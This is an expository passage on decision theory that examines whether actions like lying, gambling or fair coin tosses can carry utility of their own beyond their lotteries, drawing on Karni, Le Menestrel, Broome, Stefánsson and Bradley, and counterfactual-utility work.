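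The factor k(a) makes differences between outcomes matter more or less. For example, let u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. Let a gift have k = 1 and c = 0, and let work have k = 1.2, because the person is proud of what they earn, and c = −0.1, because work is tiring. A chance p of £100 is then worth p as a gift and 1.2p − 0.1 as pay for work, and these are equal at p = 0.5. This person would rather work for a 70% chance of £100 than get the same chance as a gift, but they prefer the gift when the chance is 30%. So a preference between two actions with the same lottery can depend on what the lottery is.

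If k(a) = 1 for every action, this cannot happen, and each action adds a fixed bonus or penalty c(a) to utility, whatever the lottery. We can test for this by observing someone's choices. If k(a) = 1 and they are indifferent between lying with a 30% chance of £100 and telling the truth with a 20% chance, they must also be indifferent between lying with an 80% chance and telling the truth with a 70% chance.

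Same-distribution indifference is the case k(a) = 1 and c(a) = 0 for every action. Then u(a, x) = u(x), and von Neumann and Morgenstern's function is enough. (If k and c have other values but are the same for all actions, a change of scale turns them into 1 and 0.)

### A lie at two prices

Let u(£x) = x/100, and let lying reduce utility by a fixed 0.1. Someone has a 50% chance of £100 if they tell the truth and a 55% chance if they lie. Telling the truth has an expected utility of 0.50 and lying has 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, so this person tells the truth. If the prize is £1,000, telling the truth has an expected utility of 5.0 and lying has 5.5 − 0.1 = 5.4, so the person lies. With the same 5-percentage-point gain from lying, the two options are equally good at a prize of £200.

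A person who satisfies same-distribution indifference and prefers more money would lie for either prize, and for any smaller one. Lying gives a lottery that stochastically dominates the one from telling the truth, so a person who refuses to lie chooses the dominated lottery. That person may still respect stochastic dominance when the action is the same, for example by always preferring a 55% chance of a prize to a 50% chance of the same prize when both involve telling the truth.

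The same fixed loss of utility from lying explains both the refusal to lie for £100 and the lie for £1,000, so the two choices are also consistent with each other. An observer doesn't need to explain the refusal as a principle and the lie as a lapse.

In the standard theory, multiplying u by 10 changes no choices, but here it can change them if c stays the same. With the new u, telling the truth for a 50% chance of £100 is worth 5.0 and lying for a 55% chance is worth 5.5 − 0.1 = 5.4, so the person now appears willing to lie for the extra 5 percentage points. To leave choices unchanged, we have to multiply the cost by 10 as well. Adding a constant to u is still harmless, because it raises the value of every action equally. The meaning of a cost of 0.1 therefore depends on the scale of u. On the original scale, where the utilities of nothing and £100 differ by 1, it means that lying is as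 bad as losing a tenth of that difference, or 10 percentage points of the chance of £100.

Lying lowers utility by a fixed 0.1, but the amount of money needed to make up for it can depend on how much the person would otherwise get. With u(£x) = x/100, the amount is always £10. Suppose instead that u(£x) is the square root of x/100, so that extra money matters less to people who have more. Someone who would get nothing by telling the truth then needs only £1 to make up for lying, since the square root of 1/100 is 0.1. Someone who would get £100 by telling the truth needs £121, or £21 more, since the square root of 1 is 1 and the square root of 1.21 is 1.1.

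### False risk aversion

An analyst who wrongly assumes same-distribution indifference can also measure u incorrectly. Suppose a person has u(£x) = x/100, so they are risk-neutral about money. They dislike casinos, and visiting one lowers their utility by 0.1. The analyst offers gambles at a casino and pays sure sums by bank transfer, and the transfer itself has no effect on their utility.

A 50% chance of £100 at the casino is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, the same as a sure £40. The analyst sets u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, finds that the person is indifferent between the two options, and infers that u(£40) = 0.5. This makes the person look willing to give up £10 of expected winnings to avoid risk, but their actual reason is that they dislike the casino.

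| Sure sum by transfer | True utility | Equally good chance of £100 at the casino |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 10% |
| £20 | 0.20 | 30% |
| £40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| £80 | 0.80 | 90% |
| £95 | 0.95 | none |

No chance of winning £100 at the casino is high enough to match a sure £95, because even a game that is certain to pay £100 is worth only 0.9 there. The analyst might conclude that the person violates continuity or attaches extraordinary value to certainty. The row for £0 is a useful warning, because the analyst has set u(£0) = 0 but the person's choices seem to imply that u(£0) = 0.1.

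The error also leads to wrong predictions. Suppose the person is already at the casino and can choose between a 90% chance of £40 and a 40% chance of £100. With u(£40) = 0.5, the analyst calculates 0.45 for the £40 gamble and 0.40 for the £100 gamble, and predicts that the person will choose the £40 gamble. The correct values are 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.26 and 0.40 − 0.1 = 0.30, so the person chooses the £100 gamble.

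Comparing gambles only with other gambles avoids this kind of bias, as *A Process Approach to the Utility for Gambling* (Le Menestrel, 2001) points out. The action is then the same on both sides. At the casino, this person finds a 50% chance of £40 exactly as good as a 20% chance of £100. Being at the casino lowers the utility of both gambles by the same amount, which cancels out, so half of u(£40) equals 0.2, and u(£40) is 0.4, the correct value.

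Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove (2001), in *The Domain and Interpretation of Utility Functions*, make a similar point about a balance with arms of unequal length. A lighter object hung from the longer arm can tip the balance against a heavier one, so a level balance does not show that two objects have the same mass. To test whether they do, one can put each in turn on the same side and see whether the balance behaves identically.

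### Karni's actions, effects and bets

In the examples so far, the probabilities are known. The economist Edi Karni developed a theory, published in 2006 and restated in 2007, in which an action can affect a person's welfare directly and also change how likely the person thinks various results are. *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni 2007) gives the example of someone who starts dieting and exercising to reduce the risk of a heart attack, and also buys health and life insurance. The diet and exercise are the action, and the possible states of health are what Karni calls effects. The insurance is a bet whose payout depends on the effect. Effects resolve uncertainty as Savage's states do, but people can influence how likely each effect is.

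Karni's theory concerns preferences among pairs of an action and a bet. Its axioms include completeness, transitivity and continuity. Another axiom requires that how strongly a person prefers one payment to another, given a particular effect, does not depend on the action that led to it. Under these axioms and some assumptions about the range of actions and bets available, the value of action a with bet b is

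f_a( Σ π(θ; a)u(b(θ), θ) ), summed over effects θ.

Here b(θ) is the payment if effect θ occurs, and π(θ; a) is the probability of θ if the person takes action a. The utility of money can depend on the effect, since £10,000 may be worth more or less to someone who has had a heart attack. The increasing function f_a represents the action's direct influence on welfare. It need not be linear, so a formula of this kind could also describe the person who minds lying most when the result is uncertain.

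Karni compares actions using bets that leave a person indifferent among all the actions, because the person's dislike of each action itself exactly offsets the better chances it brings. These bets provide levels of value shared across actions, like the two comparisons that joined the scales for lying and telling the truth.

A later version has a simpler formula. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, considers plans that specify an action and a bet for each piece of information a person might receive, such as a blood-test result. Karni published the theory in 2011. After observation x, the value of action a with bet b is

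Σ π(θ | x, a)u(b(θ), θ) + v(a).

The term v(a) has the same role as the fixed bonus or cost c(a). If two diets lead to the same risk of a heart attack, a person may prefer the one with better food.

Suppose the probability of a heart attack is 20% without the diet and 10% with it. Let utility be 1 if the person has no heart attack and 0 if they have one, and let v be −0.05 for dieting and 0 for not dieting. Without insurance, dieting is worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and not dieting is worth 0.80, so the person diets. Now suppose an insurance policy makes utility 0.9 whether or not a heart attack occurs. Dieting is then worth 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and not dieting is worth 0.90, so the person stops dieting. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is one of the main applications of the theory.

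Karni calls a bet like this policy a constant utility bet. Under such a bet, how an action changes the probabilities doesn't matter, so any preference between actions is due to their direct disutility. This lets us separate v(a) from π, but only if money can compensate for every effect. If no payment could make up for a heart attack, there may be no constant utility bets, as Karni acknowledges, in which case the method fails.

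Karni's main purpose is to measure beliefs. In Savage's theory, choices alone do not determine a person's probabilities. If we double one state's probability relative to the others and halve the utility of every outcome in it, the person's choices stay the same. Savage avoids this ambiguity by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, but we cannot test that assumption by observing choices.

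Karni uses a boat race to show how the ambiguity can cause trouble. An owner cannot observe how hard the skipper trains the crew, so the skipper's pay depends on where the boat finishes. The skipper cares about winning apart from the pay, but the owner doesn't know this and assumes that they share the same beliefs about the race. At first the mistake is harmless, because the owner's false account of the skipper implies the same choices as the true one. Then one of the three boats withdraws, and the owner writes a new contract based on updated probabilities. Because the original probabilities were wrong, a contract meant to encourage hard training may lead the skipper to train the crew only lightly.

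A fixed v(a) cannot describe every action, because some actions also change attitudes to risk. For example, an expensive treatment leaves a patient with less money, which may make the patient more cautious about financial risks. Karni (2013), in *Bayesian decision theory with action-dependent probabilities and risk attitudes*, extends the theory to allow for this effect and considers the extension essential when actions involve money.

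### Le Menestrel's ranking of processes

Le Menestrel assumes much less about how the value of an action combines with the value of its lottery. He calls an action a "process" and the lottery it induces a "consequence". Each process a has one consequence, g(a), and people choose among the available pairs (a, g(a)).

The model has six axioms. Under three of them, a person's rankings of the available pairs, of the processes and of the consequences are each complete and transitive. Two more apply independence and continuity to the ranking of consequences, so that an expected utility function u represents it. The remaining axiom, which Le Menestrel calls optimality, connects the three rankings. If process a is at least as good as process b, and g(a) is at least as good as g(b), then the pair (a, g(a)) is at least as good as (b, g(b)).

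The optimality axiom does not determine what happens when one option has the better process and the other has the better consequence. Two propositions follow from it:

- If someone strictly prefers (b, g(b)) to (a, g(a)) although g(a) is at least as good a consequence as g(b), then they must strictly prefer b as a process.
- If someone strictly prefers (b, g(b)) to (a, g(a)) although a is at least as good a process as b, then they must strictly prefer g(b) as a consequence.

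If the conclusion were false in either case, a would be at least as good as b in both respects, so by optimality the person could not strictly prefer b. For example, someone who refuses to tell a lie that would raise their chance of getting £100 from 50% to 55% must prefer telling the truth as a process. If the same person lies for £1,000, their choice does not show whether they still dislike lying, because the better consequence could have outweighed the dislike.

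Le Menestrel applies this reasoning to a version of Allais's choices. Many people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. Both are gambles, so Le Menestrel treats the process as the same and infers that the first has the better consequence for them. By independence, a lottery with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing must then be a better consequence than 1 million for certain. Someone with these preferences who takes the certain million must prefer not gambling as a process. On this account, the person's ranking of lotteries as consequences satisfies independence, and a dislike of gambling explains the apparent violation.

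This explanation implies that the person would still take the sure sum if it rose above 1 million and the gamble stayed the same, so choosing the gamble then would refute it. Le Menestrel keeps "gambling" and "not gambling" out of the description of outcomes because he argues that expected utility theory cannot assign probabilities to "not gambling" without contradiction.

His model yields a numerical scale for consequences but only a ranking for processes, because an action normally fixes its lottery. Suppose a job applicant has a 40% chance of being hired if they are honest about their qualifications and a 60% chance if they lie. Nobody can offer them honesty with a 60% chance or a lie with a 40% chance. With ten actions that each induce a different lottery, there are 100 conceivable pairs of action and lottery, but only ten of them exist.

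To measure how much the applicant minds lying, we needed comparisons such as "lying with a 55% chance is as good as telling the truth with a 45% chance". Conjoint measurement, the standard method for measuring two factors together, requires that we can combine any level of one factor with any level of the other. Le Menestrel points out that processes and consequences do not meet this condition. If the applicant is honest, we can infer that they prefer honesty as a process, but not by how much.

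There are partial ways around the obstacle. In Karni's theory, the bets change the payments attached to an action while the action stays the same, so people can compare far more pairs. An experimenter can do much the same by changing the prize for a lie. Suppose a lie adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning, and a person with u(£x) = x/100 refuses to lie for £190 but lies for £210. If lying has a fixed utility cost, that cost is between 0.095 and 0.105. This calculation subtracts the cost from expected utility, a step that relies on an assumption Le Menestrel does not make. It also treats a lie for £210 as the same action as a lie for £190. If someone thinks a lie is worse the more money it brings in, their cost of lying is not fixed, and we need the general function u(a, x) to describe their choices.

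## Can the action simply be counted as part of the outcome?

Many theorists would keep von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as it is and describe the outcomes more fully. For a person who minds lying, "£100 won by lying" and "£100 won honestly" are different outcomes, so calling both "£100" leaves out something that matters. An enlarged outcome is one whose description includes the action or process that led to it. With enlarged outcomes, a person can care about actions and still satisfy all four axioms.

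### Writing the action into the outcome

*Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen, 1997) argues that people may care about the process of choice, including who does the choosing. Sen calls the final result alone a culmination outcome, and the result together with the process a comprehensive outcome. For example, a guest at a garden party may be delighted when the host leads them to the most comfortable chair, but unwilling to walk over and take it themselves. The guest ends up in the same chair either way, so the two cases have the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes.

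Suppose a lie gives someone a 55% chance of £100. As a lottery over enlarged outcomes, it gives probability 0.55 to "£100 after lying" and 0.45 to "nothing after lying". If the person's preferences among all lotteries over enlarged outcomes satisfy the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a utility function for those outcomes, and the lie is worth

0.55u(lie, £100) + 0.45u(lie, £0).

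If the action is counted as part of the outcome, expected utility is Σ p(x)u(a, x), which has the same form as the formula for a person who cares about actions. Someone who turns down a higher chance of £100 by lying for a 50% chance of £100 won honestly is then no longer choosing a stochastically dominated lottery, because £100 won by lying is a worse outcome for them than £100 won honestly.

If every outcome includes the action that produced it, two different actions never induce the same lottery, so same-distribution indifference still holds but no longer restricts preferences between actions. Whether the theory requires indifference between the coin bet and the die bet then depends on whether the prize is described as "£100" or "£100 from a coin".

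If the action is counted as part of the outcome, the person must also rank lotteries that no available action could produce, as in O'Callaghan's flood example. Sen points out that people may have to choose before they have finished judging their options. Le Menestrel notes that Sen's ranking of comprehensive outcomes is incomplete for this kind of reason, which violates the first axiom.

### One treat and two children

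The best-known hard case comes from the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 criticism of Harsanyi's theorem about social choice. Harsanyi had shown that if individuals and society all satisfy the expected utility axioms, and society prefers whatever its members all prefer, then society maximises a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates Diamond's objection with one kidney and two patients. Each patient has utility 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and society adds the two utilities. Giving the kidney to either patient yields a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 1/2, so the total is again 1. Society therefore has no reason to prefer the coin toss, though many people would think it fairer.

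In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina gives a version of the problem in which a mother has two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and one treat that she can't divide. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, but she would rather toss a fair coin than do either.

No utility function over who gets the treat fits these preferences. Since she is indifferent between the children, u(Abigail) and u(Benjamin) must be the same number, say k. The coin toss then has expected utility ½k + ½k = k, the same as giving the treat to either child, so her preference for the toss would require k to be greater than k.

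She violates the independence axiom. She finds "Abigail" as good as "Benjamin", so the axiom requires her to be indifferent between an equal mixture of the two, which is the coin toss, and an equal mixture of "Benjamin" with itself, which is just "Benjamin".

She need not violate same-distribution indifference, because her three options give Abigail different chances of getting the treat. If she ranks the options by p(1 − p), where p is Abigail's chance, the toss scores 1/4 and each outright gift scores 0. She would then be equally happy to use a die with the same odds as the coin. She has an action-level preference only if something besides the odds matters to her. For example, she might think it fair to toss a coin in front of the children but not to give the treat to whichever child comes home first, even when both are equally likely to be first.

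The conflict with independence does not depend on her caring equally about the children. In *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine show that even very weak requirements of ex ante fairness, meaning fairness in people's chances before the draw, are inconsistent with the axiom. They also criticise several well-known models of altruism and fairness for being unable to represent a concern for fair chances when economists extend them to lotteries by taking expected utilities.

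### Adding "by a fair toss"

The usual repair is to treat "Abigail gets the treat by a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" as different outcomes, and likewise for Benjamin. If the two fair-toss outcomes have utility 1 and the two picked outcomes have utility 0, tossing the coin is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 and picking either child is worth 0, so the mother maximises expected utility by tossing the coin.

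The repair also explains why the mother doesn't keep tossing. Suppose the coin lands in Abigail's favour. If outcomes record only who gets the treat, the mother again prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat. In Machina's story, Benjamin points this out and she tells him that he has had his chance. With enlarged outcomes her answer makes sense, because giving Abigail the treat now counts as giving it "by a fair toss" and is worth 1, as much as another toss. This matters for Peter Hammond's argument that people who violate independence end up abandoning their own plans.

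Unlike Machina's mother, participants in a laboratory experiment most often chose the option with fair chances before the uncertainty was resolved, then switched to the option with the fairer result afterwards (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2018, *When Fair Isn't Fair*). A fixed bonus for results that come from a fair draw would not explain the switch, since the bonus should still count after the draw. Possible explanations discussed in the paper include time inconsistency and people not judging options by their consequences at all.

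There is also a loss of predictive content. Suppose the mother can use biased coins, and "by a fair toss" becomes "by a toss that gave Abigail a chance p". A coin with bias p is then worth

p·u(Abigail, p) + (1 − p)·u(Benjamin, p).

If both utilities equal 4p(1 − p), a fair coin is worth 1, a coin that favours Abigail 70% of the time is worth 0.84, and picking a child is worth 0. But we could just as easily fit the preferences of a mother who likes the 70% coin best, the fair coin next and a 60% coin least, by giving both outcomes of each coin a utility that matches the coin's place in her ranking. Each enlarged outcome appears with only one coin, so we can't infer her attitude to one coin from her attitude to another.

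Adding "by lying" to an outcome has a much smaller drawback. "£100 after lying" can result from a lie with a 10% chance of success, a 55% chance or any other, and its utility must be the same in each case. That is why two comparisons were enough to fix the value of lying at every chance of £100. An enlarged outcome is therefore most useful when it appears in many different lotteries.

### Can any difference be written in?

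If we may distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, no pattern of preferences violates the axioms. The philosopher John Broome illustrates this with Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences go in a circle and so violate transitivity. The circle disappears if we split "home" into "home without cowardice", which he ranks first, and "home as a coward", which he ranks last.

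The same method works on any cycle of preferences. Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* that if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can rank "A when the alternative is B" highest and "A when the alternative is C" lowest. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat because of his feelings about each pairing. Herb looks irrational, but splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes in this way makes his preferences transitive.

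Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If Maurice really would be a coward to stay at home, the cowardice makes staying at home worse, so it is a justifier. But if pairing Fiat with Volkswagen does not affect how good the shares are, Herb may not split the outcome, and his preferences remain circular.

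Broome's rule would let the mother distinguish a treat won by a fair toss from one given to a favourite, provided that unfairness makes an outcome worse. It would also let a person distinguish winning £100 by lying from winning it honestly. But if £100 is equally good whether it comes from a coin or a die, the coin bet and the die bet have the same outcomes, and a rational person must be indifferent between them. We then have to know which differences can justify a preference to decide whether a preference between two bets is irrational, and the axioms don't specify those differences.

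This is a large concession for anyone who thinks that rationality is only a matter of consistency. On that view, which derives from David Hume, only combinations of preferences can be irrational. Broome must say that some preferences are irrational in themselves, such as a preference between outcomes that do not differ in any justifier.

Filipović doubts that we can draw the line in a principled way. Suppose Maurice is not worried about cowardice, but if he stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having turned down a trip to them. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's dislike of Fiat next to Volkswagen is not. If feeling silly is not a justifier, Maurice must ignore something that matters to him, and it is unclear what he gains by this.

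James Dreier and Mamou have both tried to avoid Broome's restriction. Dreier allows redescription but requires people to have consistent preferences even between options they could never choose between. Maurice, for example, must prefer staying at home without cowardice to going mountaineering, even though staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is on offer. Some people would fail this test, so transitivity still rules out some preferences. Filipović objects that Herb could pass it by having suitable hypothetical preferences, while his choices among the shares remained circular. Mamou holds that a description should include everything relevant to the person from the start, leaving nothing to redescribe. But Herb's feelings about each pairing are relevant to him, so the description would include them. Filipović suggests giving up the finer descriptions and accepting that rationality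 requires transitivity in some kinds of decision but not in others.

### Outcomes that cannot exist

Le Menestrel's objection would apply even if everyone agreed about which differences matter. Return to the person in his version of Allais's choices who prefers a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million, and add "gambled for", written G, to the description of each prize:

0.10u(G, €5m) + 0.90u(G, €0) > 0.11u(G, €1m) + 0.89u(G, €0).

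Now add 0.89u(G, €1m) to both sides and subtract 0.89u(G, €0) from both. The result is

0.10u(G, €5m) + 0.89u(G, €1m) + 0.01u(G, €0) > u(G, €1m).

The right side is the value of being certain to receive €1 million that one has gambled for. This is impossible, because someone who is certain to receive a prize is not gambling for it. Le Menestrel concludes that expected utility theory cannot treat gambling as an attribute of outcomes, because it would then have to rank options that cannot exist.

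A defender can reply that decision theorists already use imaginary options. Savage's theory includes constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, and Filipović notes that people can rarely choose one. Even without the impossible option, u(G, €1m) helps determine the value of the 11% gamble, and we could estimate it from choices among real gambles. However, ranking an option whose description is contradictory is different from imagining one that happens to be unavailable. The theorem's axioms cover all lotteries over the outcomes, so the defender must either include preferences about contradictory options or use a version of the theorem that covers fewer lotteries.

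This problem arises for "by a fair toss" but not for lying. A person can lie and be certain of £100, but the mother can't arrange for Abigail to be certain of getting the treat by a fair toss. A lottery that gives "Abigail by a fair toss" a probability of 70% and "Benjamin by a fair toss" a probability of 30% is also impossible, but the axioms require her to rank it.

### Giving value to chances

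We can learn that Abigail won a fair toss and judge how good that news is, even though nobody can choose in advance that she will win. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, use such judgements to let chances themselves have value. They work with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns a desirability to every proposition, including propositions about what the chances were.

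Stefánsson and Bradley's example of Bob resembles Machina's. Bob's father has a spare watch and plans to give it to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but the plan outrages him, and he is satisfied once his father decides to toss a coin for it. Bob thinks not getting the watch is much worse if he never had a chance of getting it. In another example, Ann, a mountaineer, doesn't want to be killed or injured, but she thinks a climb is worth little unless there is some risk of both. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that excitement alone doesn't explain her preference, because she would value a simulated climb much less even if it were just as exciting, and because her pride in controlling her fear depends on the danger being real.

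Bob and Ann violate a principle that Stefánsson and Bradley call Chance Neutrality, which says that once we know what happened, it does not matter how likely it was. To see what the principle does, let L be the proposition that outcomes A₁, ..., Aₙ have chances α₁, ..., αₙ. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of L is an average of the desirabilities of the ways it could turn out:

V(L) = Σ P(Aᵢ given L)·V(Aᵢ and L).

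By David Lewis's Principal Principle, people should believe in an outcome to the same degree as its known chance, so P(Aᵢ given L) is αᵢ. Chance Neutrality adds that V(Aᵢ and L) equals V(Aᵢ). Together they imply

V(L) = Σ αᵢV(Aᵢ),

which Stefánsson and Bradley call Linearity, and which is in effect von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected utility. So anyone who accepts the Principal Principle but thinks it can be rational to violate Linearity must also think it can be rational to violate Chance Neutrality.

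Stefánsson and Bradley's main argument against Linearity comes from a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose that, however rich she is, a person turns down a 50-50 bet to win $11 or lose $10, and that an extra dollar never adds more utility as she gets richer. Under Linearity, she must value the 11th dollar above her current wealth at most 10/11 as much as the 10th-to-last dollar she already has. She would also turn down the bet if she were $21 richer, so the 32nd extra dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much as the 11th. After ten such steps, the 200th extra dollar is worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 39%, as much as the 10th-to-last dollar she has. Extra money loses value so quickly that she must refuse a 50-50 bet in which she could lose $145, however much she could win. Stefánsson and Bradley think a person can reasonably refuse the small bet and accept some of the large ones,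 because she may dislike the risk itself.

The argument assumes that she has a single utility function for total wealth. It would fail for someone who evaluates gains and losses relative to her current wealth, but a defender of Linearity would then have to include that starting point in the outcome, which also enlarges it.

Stefánsson and Bradley describe their theory as a principled use of Broome's strategy. They object that describing Bob's results as "no watch, fair treatment" and "no watch, unfair treatment" saves Chance Neutrality only in form, because Bob's chance of getting the watch is what makes the treatment fair. They therefore include chances explicitly in the outcome and drop Chance Neutrality. A person who values chances for their own sake may still satisfy Independence.

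The theory avoids Le Menestrel's contradiction, since "Abigail got the treat and had a 50% chance" is a possible piece of news. It does not by itself restore the lost predictions about biased coins, because V(Aᵢ and L) can differ for every set of chances. But it does limit a person's attitudes when the chances are unknown. If a mother thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or to favour Abigail 70% of the time, she must value tossing it halfway between tossing a coin known to be fair and one known to have that bias.

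The theory can predict more only with assumptions about how the value of a chance varies with its size. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, suggests that chances may have diminishing marginal utility, so that a rise from 0% to 50% is worth more than a rise from 50% to 100%. In Ellsberg's example, a person who values chances this way prefers the fair coin's known 50% chance to an unknown chance from the urn that averages 50%, just as a person with diminishing marginal utility for money prefers a sure £50 to an even chance of £100 or nothing.

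### Counting what would have happened

Another option is to include in the outcome what the rejected action would have led to. Bradley and Stefánsson do something similar by adding counterfactual propositions to Jeffrey's theory. The mother can then value Abigail's getting the treat more highly if Benjamin would have got it had the coin landed the other way. They show that preferences like hers, and like those in Allais's example, can maximise desirability in Jeffrey's sense even though they do not maximise expected utility.

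Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem directly to outcomes of this kind. For two actions, 0 and 1, they write utility as u(d; y₀, y₁), where d is the chosen action, y₀ is what would happen under action 0 and y₁ is what would happen under action 1. They call y₀ and y₁ potential outcomes. Only one of them occurs, and they call it the realised outcome.

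One of their examples is a judge who can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. Suppose 1/6 of people would be rearrested before trial if released, and 1/7 if given bail. If what happens to a person under bail is independent of what would happen under release, bail prevents a rearrest for 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 of people and causes one for 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. A judge who counts a prevented rearrest half as much as a caused one compares 3/42 with 5/42 and releases everyone, although bail leads to fewer rearrests. If both rates were 1/6, both actions would give the same distribution of realised outcomes, but this judge would still strictly prefer release.

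Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil had used the same numbers to criticise this type of utility. Their version has a choice between two games of Russian roulette, and the utility function assigns a higher value to the one with a 1/6 chance of death than to the one with a 1/7 chance. They concluded that such utilities violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Koch and colleagues reply that the weights are absurd for roulette but may be reasonable for a judge who worries about harm done by the state. They also prove that a person who maximises expected counterfactual utility satisfies all four axioms, provided that the person's preferences are over lotteries on the chosen action and all the potential outcomes.

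The same person can violate the axioms if we look only at realised outcomes. Suppose three treatments, a, b and c, each lead to one of three equally likely health scores, independently of one another:

- a gives 2, 4 or 9
- b gives 1, 6 or 8
- c gives 3, 5 or 7

A doctor compares treatments two at a time and picks the one more likely to give the better health score. The doctor chooses a over b, b over c and c over a, because in each pair the first treatment has a 5/9 probability of giving the better score. These preferences are circular if they are treated as preferences among three lotteries over health scores. They are not circular if they are treated as preferences over potential outcomes, because "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c" are then different objects. The same method removed the circles in Maurice's and Herb's preferences, but the doctor will still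 choose in a circle when offered the treatments in pairs.

Independence can fail too, even if the comparison always includes all the options. In one of the paper's examples, a is certain to succeed, b succeeds half the time and c a quarter of the time. Choosing a has utility 1 if c would have failed and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 3/4. Choosing b has utility 1 if b succeeds and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 1/2. Choosing c always has utility 5/8. The ranking is then a, c, b. But b has the same chance of success as a mixture of a and c with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Since a is better than c, independence over realised outcomes requires that mixture, and therefore b, to be better than c.

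Koch and colleagues also identify the extra assumptions that lead from their utility function back to simpler ones. Leaving aside personal characteristics such as age, the results are as follows:

| Assumption added to the four axioms | What utility can depend on |
|---|---|
| none | the action and all the potential outcomes |
| for a given action, only the distribution of its own outcome matters | the action and its outcome |
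| actions with the same distribution of realised outcomes are equally good | the outcome alone |

The assumption in the last row is same-distribution indifference, here an explicit axiom that a person may accept or reject.

The theorem covers some options that nobody could choose, like Le Menestrel's sure million. It requires a ranking of what the paper calls oracle policies, which can depend on what would happen to each patient under every treatment, although a doctor observes only one of those results. It also requires comparisons between different populations of patients. If we observe only choices among policies for a single population, utility is less well determined. For example, we could add 10 to the utility of every treatment for patients who would survive whatever the doctor did, and no choice of policy would change.

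## What changes when taking a risk is itself liked or disliked?

Some people enjoy a bet apart from anything they might win, and others would pay to avoid one. Economists call this the utility of gambling. Before 1944 it was their main explanation for departures from expected utility, according to *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered* (Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker, 2004). In 1890, Alfred Marshall thought the pleasure of gambling was real but unwholesome, because it tends to produce a restless character unsuited to steady work.

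Von Neumann and Morgenstern worried that using expected values would hide any utility, positive or negative, that a person might get from the mere act of "taking a chance". They answered that they had "practically defined" utility as the quantity whose expected value people maximise, so a "specific utility of gambling" could not be "formulated free of contradiction on this level". In a footnote, they add that anyone who has seriously tried to write axioms for the concept will probably agree.

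### Love of danger and love of risk

The economist Jacob Marschak gives the example of a climber who prefers a 95% chance of survival to both an 80% chance and a 100% chance. No utility function over survival and death fits these preferences. Marschak (1951), in *Why "Should" Statisticians and Businessmen Maximize "Moral Expectation"?*, represents lotteries as points in a space whose corners are the sure outcomes. With two outcomes, the space is a line from death to survival. Expected utility changes at a constant rate along this line, so it can't peak at 95%. It is highest at a 100% chance of survival if survival has the higher utility, and at 0% if death does.

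But the climber may simply like climbing. Suppose a climb adds 0.1 to utility, however dangerous it is. Climbing with a 95% chance of survival is then worth 1.05, staying at home is worth 1, and climbing with an 80% chance is worth 0.90. These numbers fit all three preferences without giving danger itself any value. To find out whether danger matters, we could offer a climb with no risk. Someone who likes only the climbing would value it at 1.10 and choose it over the other options. Someone who still preferred the 95% climb would be choosing a higher chance of death for its own sake.

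*A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling* (Royden, Suppes and Walsh, 1959) reports that economists call this second attitude "love of danger" and distinguish it from "love of risk". A lover of risk prefers the more spread-out of two investments with the same average return, which is consistent with expected utility if each extra dollar adds more utility than the last. Love of danger is inconsistent with expected utility, as in Royden and colleagues' example of someone who plays Russian roulette because they want a higher probability of a bad outcome.

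Their own experiment measured something closer to love of risk. They offered sailors and Stanford students a choice between a sure sum of a few cents and a throw of a die with equal chances of a larger and a smaller sum. They varied the sure sum until the person wavered. The person's utility of gambling for that pair of sums was this sure sum minus the average payout of the throw. Only two people, both students, had a positive utility of gambling for every pair tested, and nobody had a negative one for every pair. One sailor was indifferent between losing 2 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 4 cents or losing $5.

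This method can't separate a taste for gambling from an ordinary utility function. Someone who maximises the expected square root of their winnings finds an even chance of £100 or nothing as good as a sure £25. By this measure, their utility of gambling is −£25, although they have no feelings about gambling. Royden and colleagues knew this, and credit Marschak with the argument that every expected-utility maximiser fits their hypothesis. For the sailors, the measured values predicted other choices better than average winnings alone did, but a curved utility function for money predicted them better still.

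### One utility function for sure things and another for gambles

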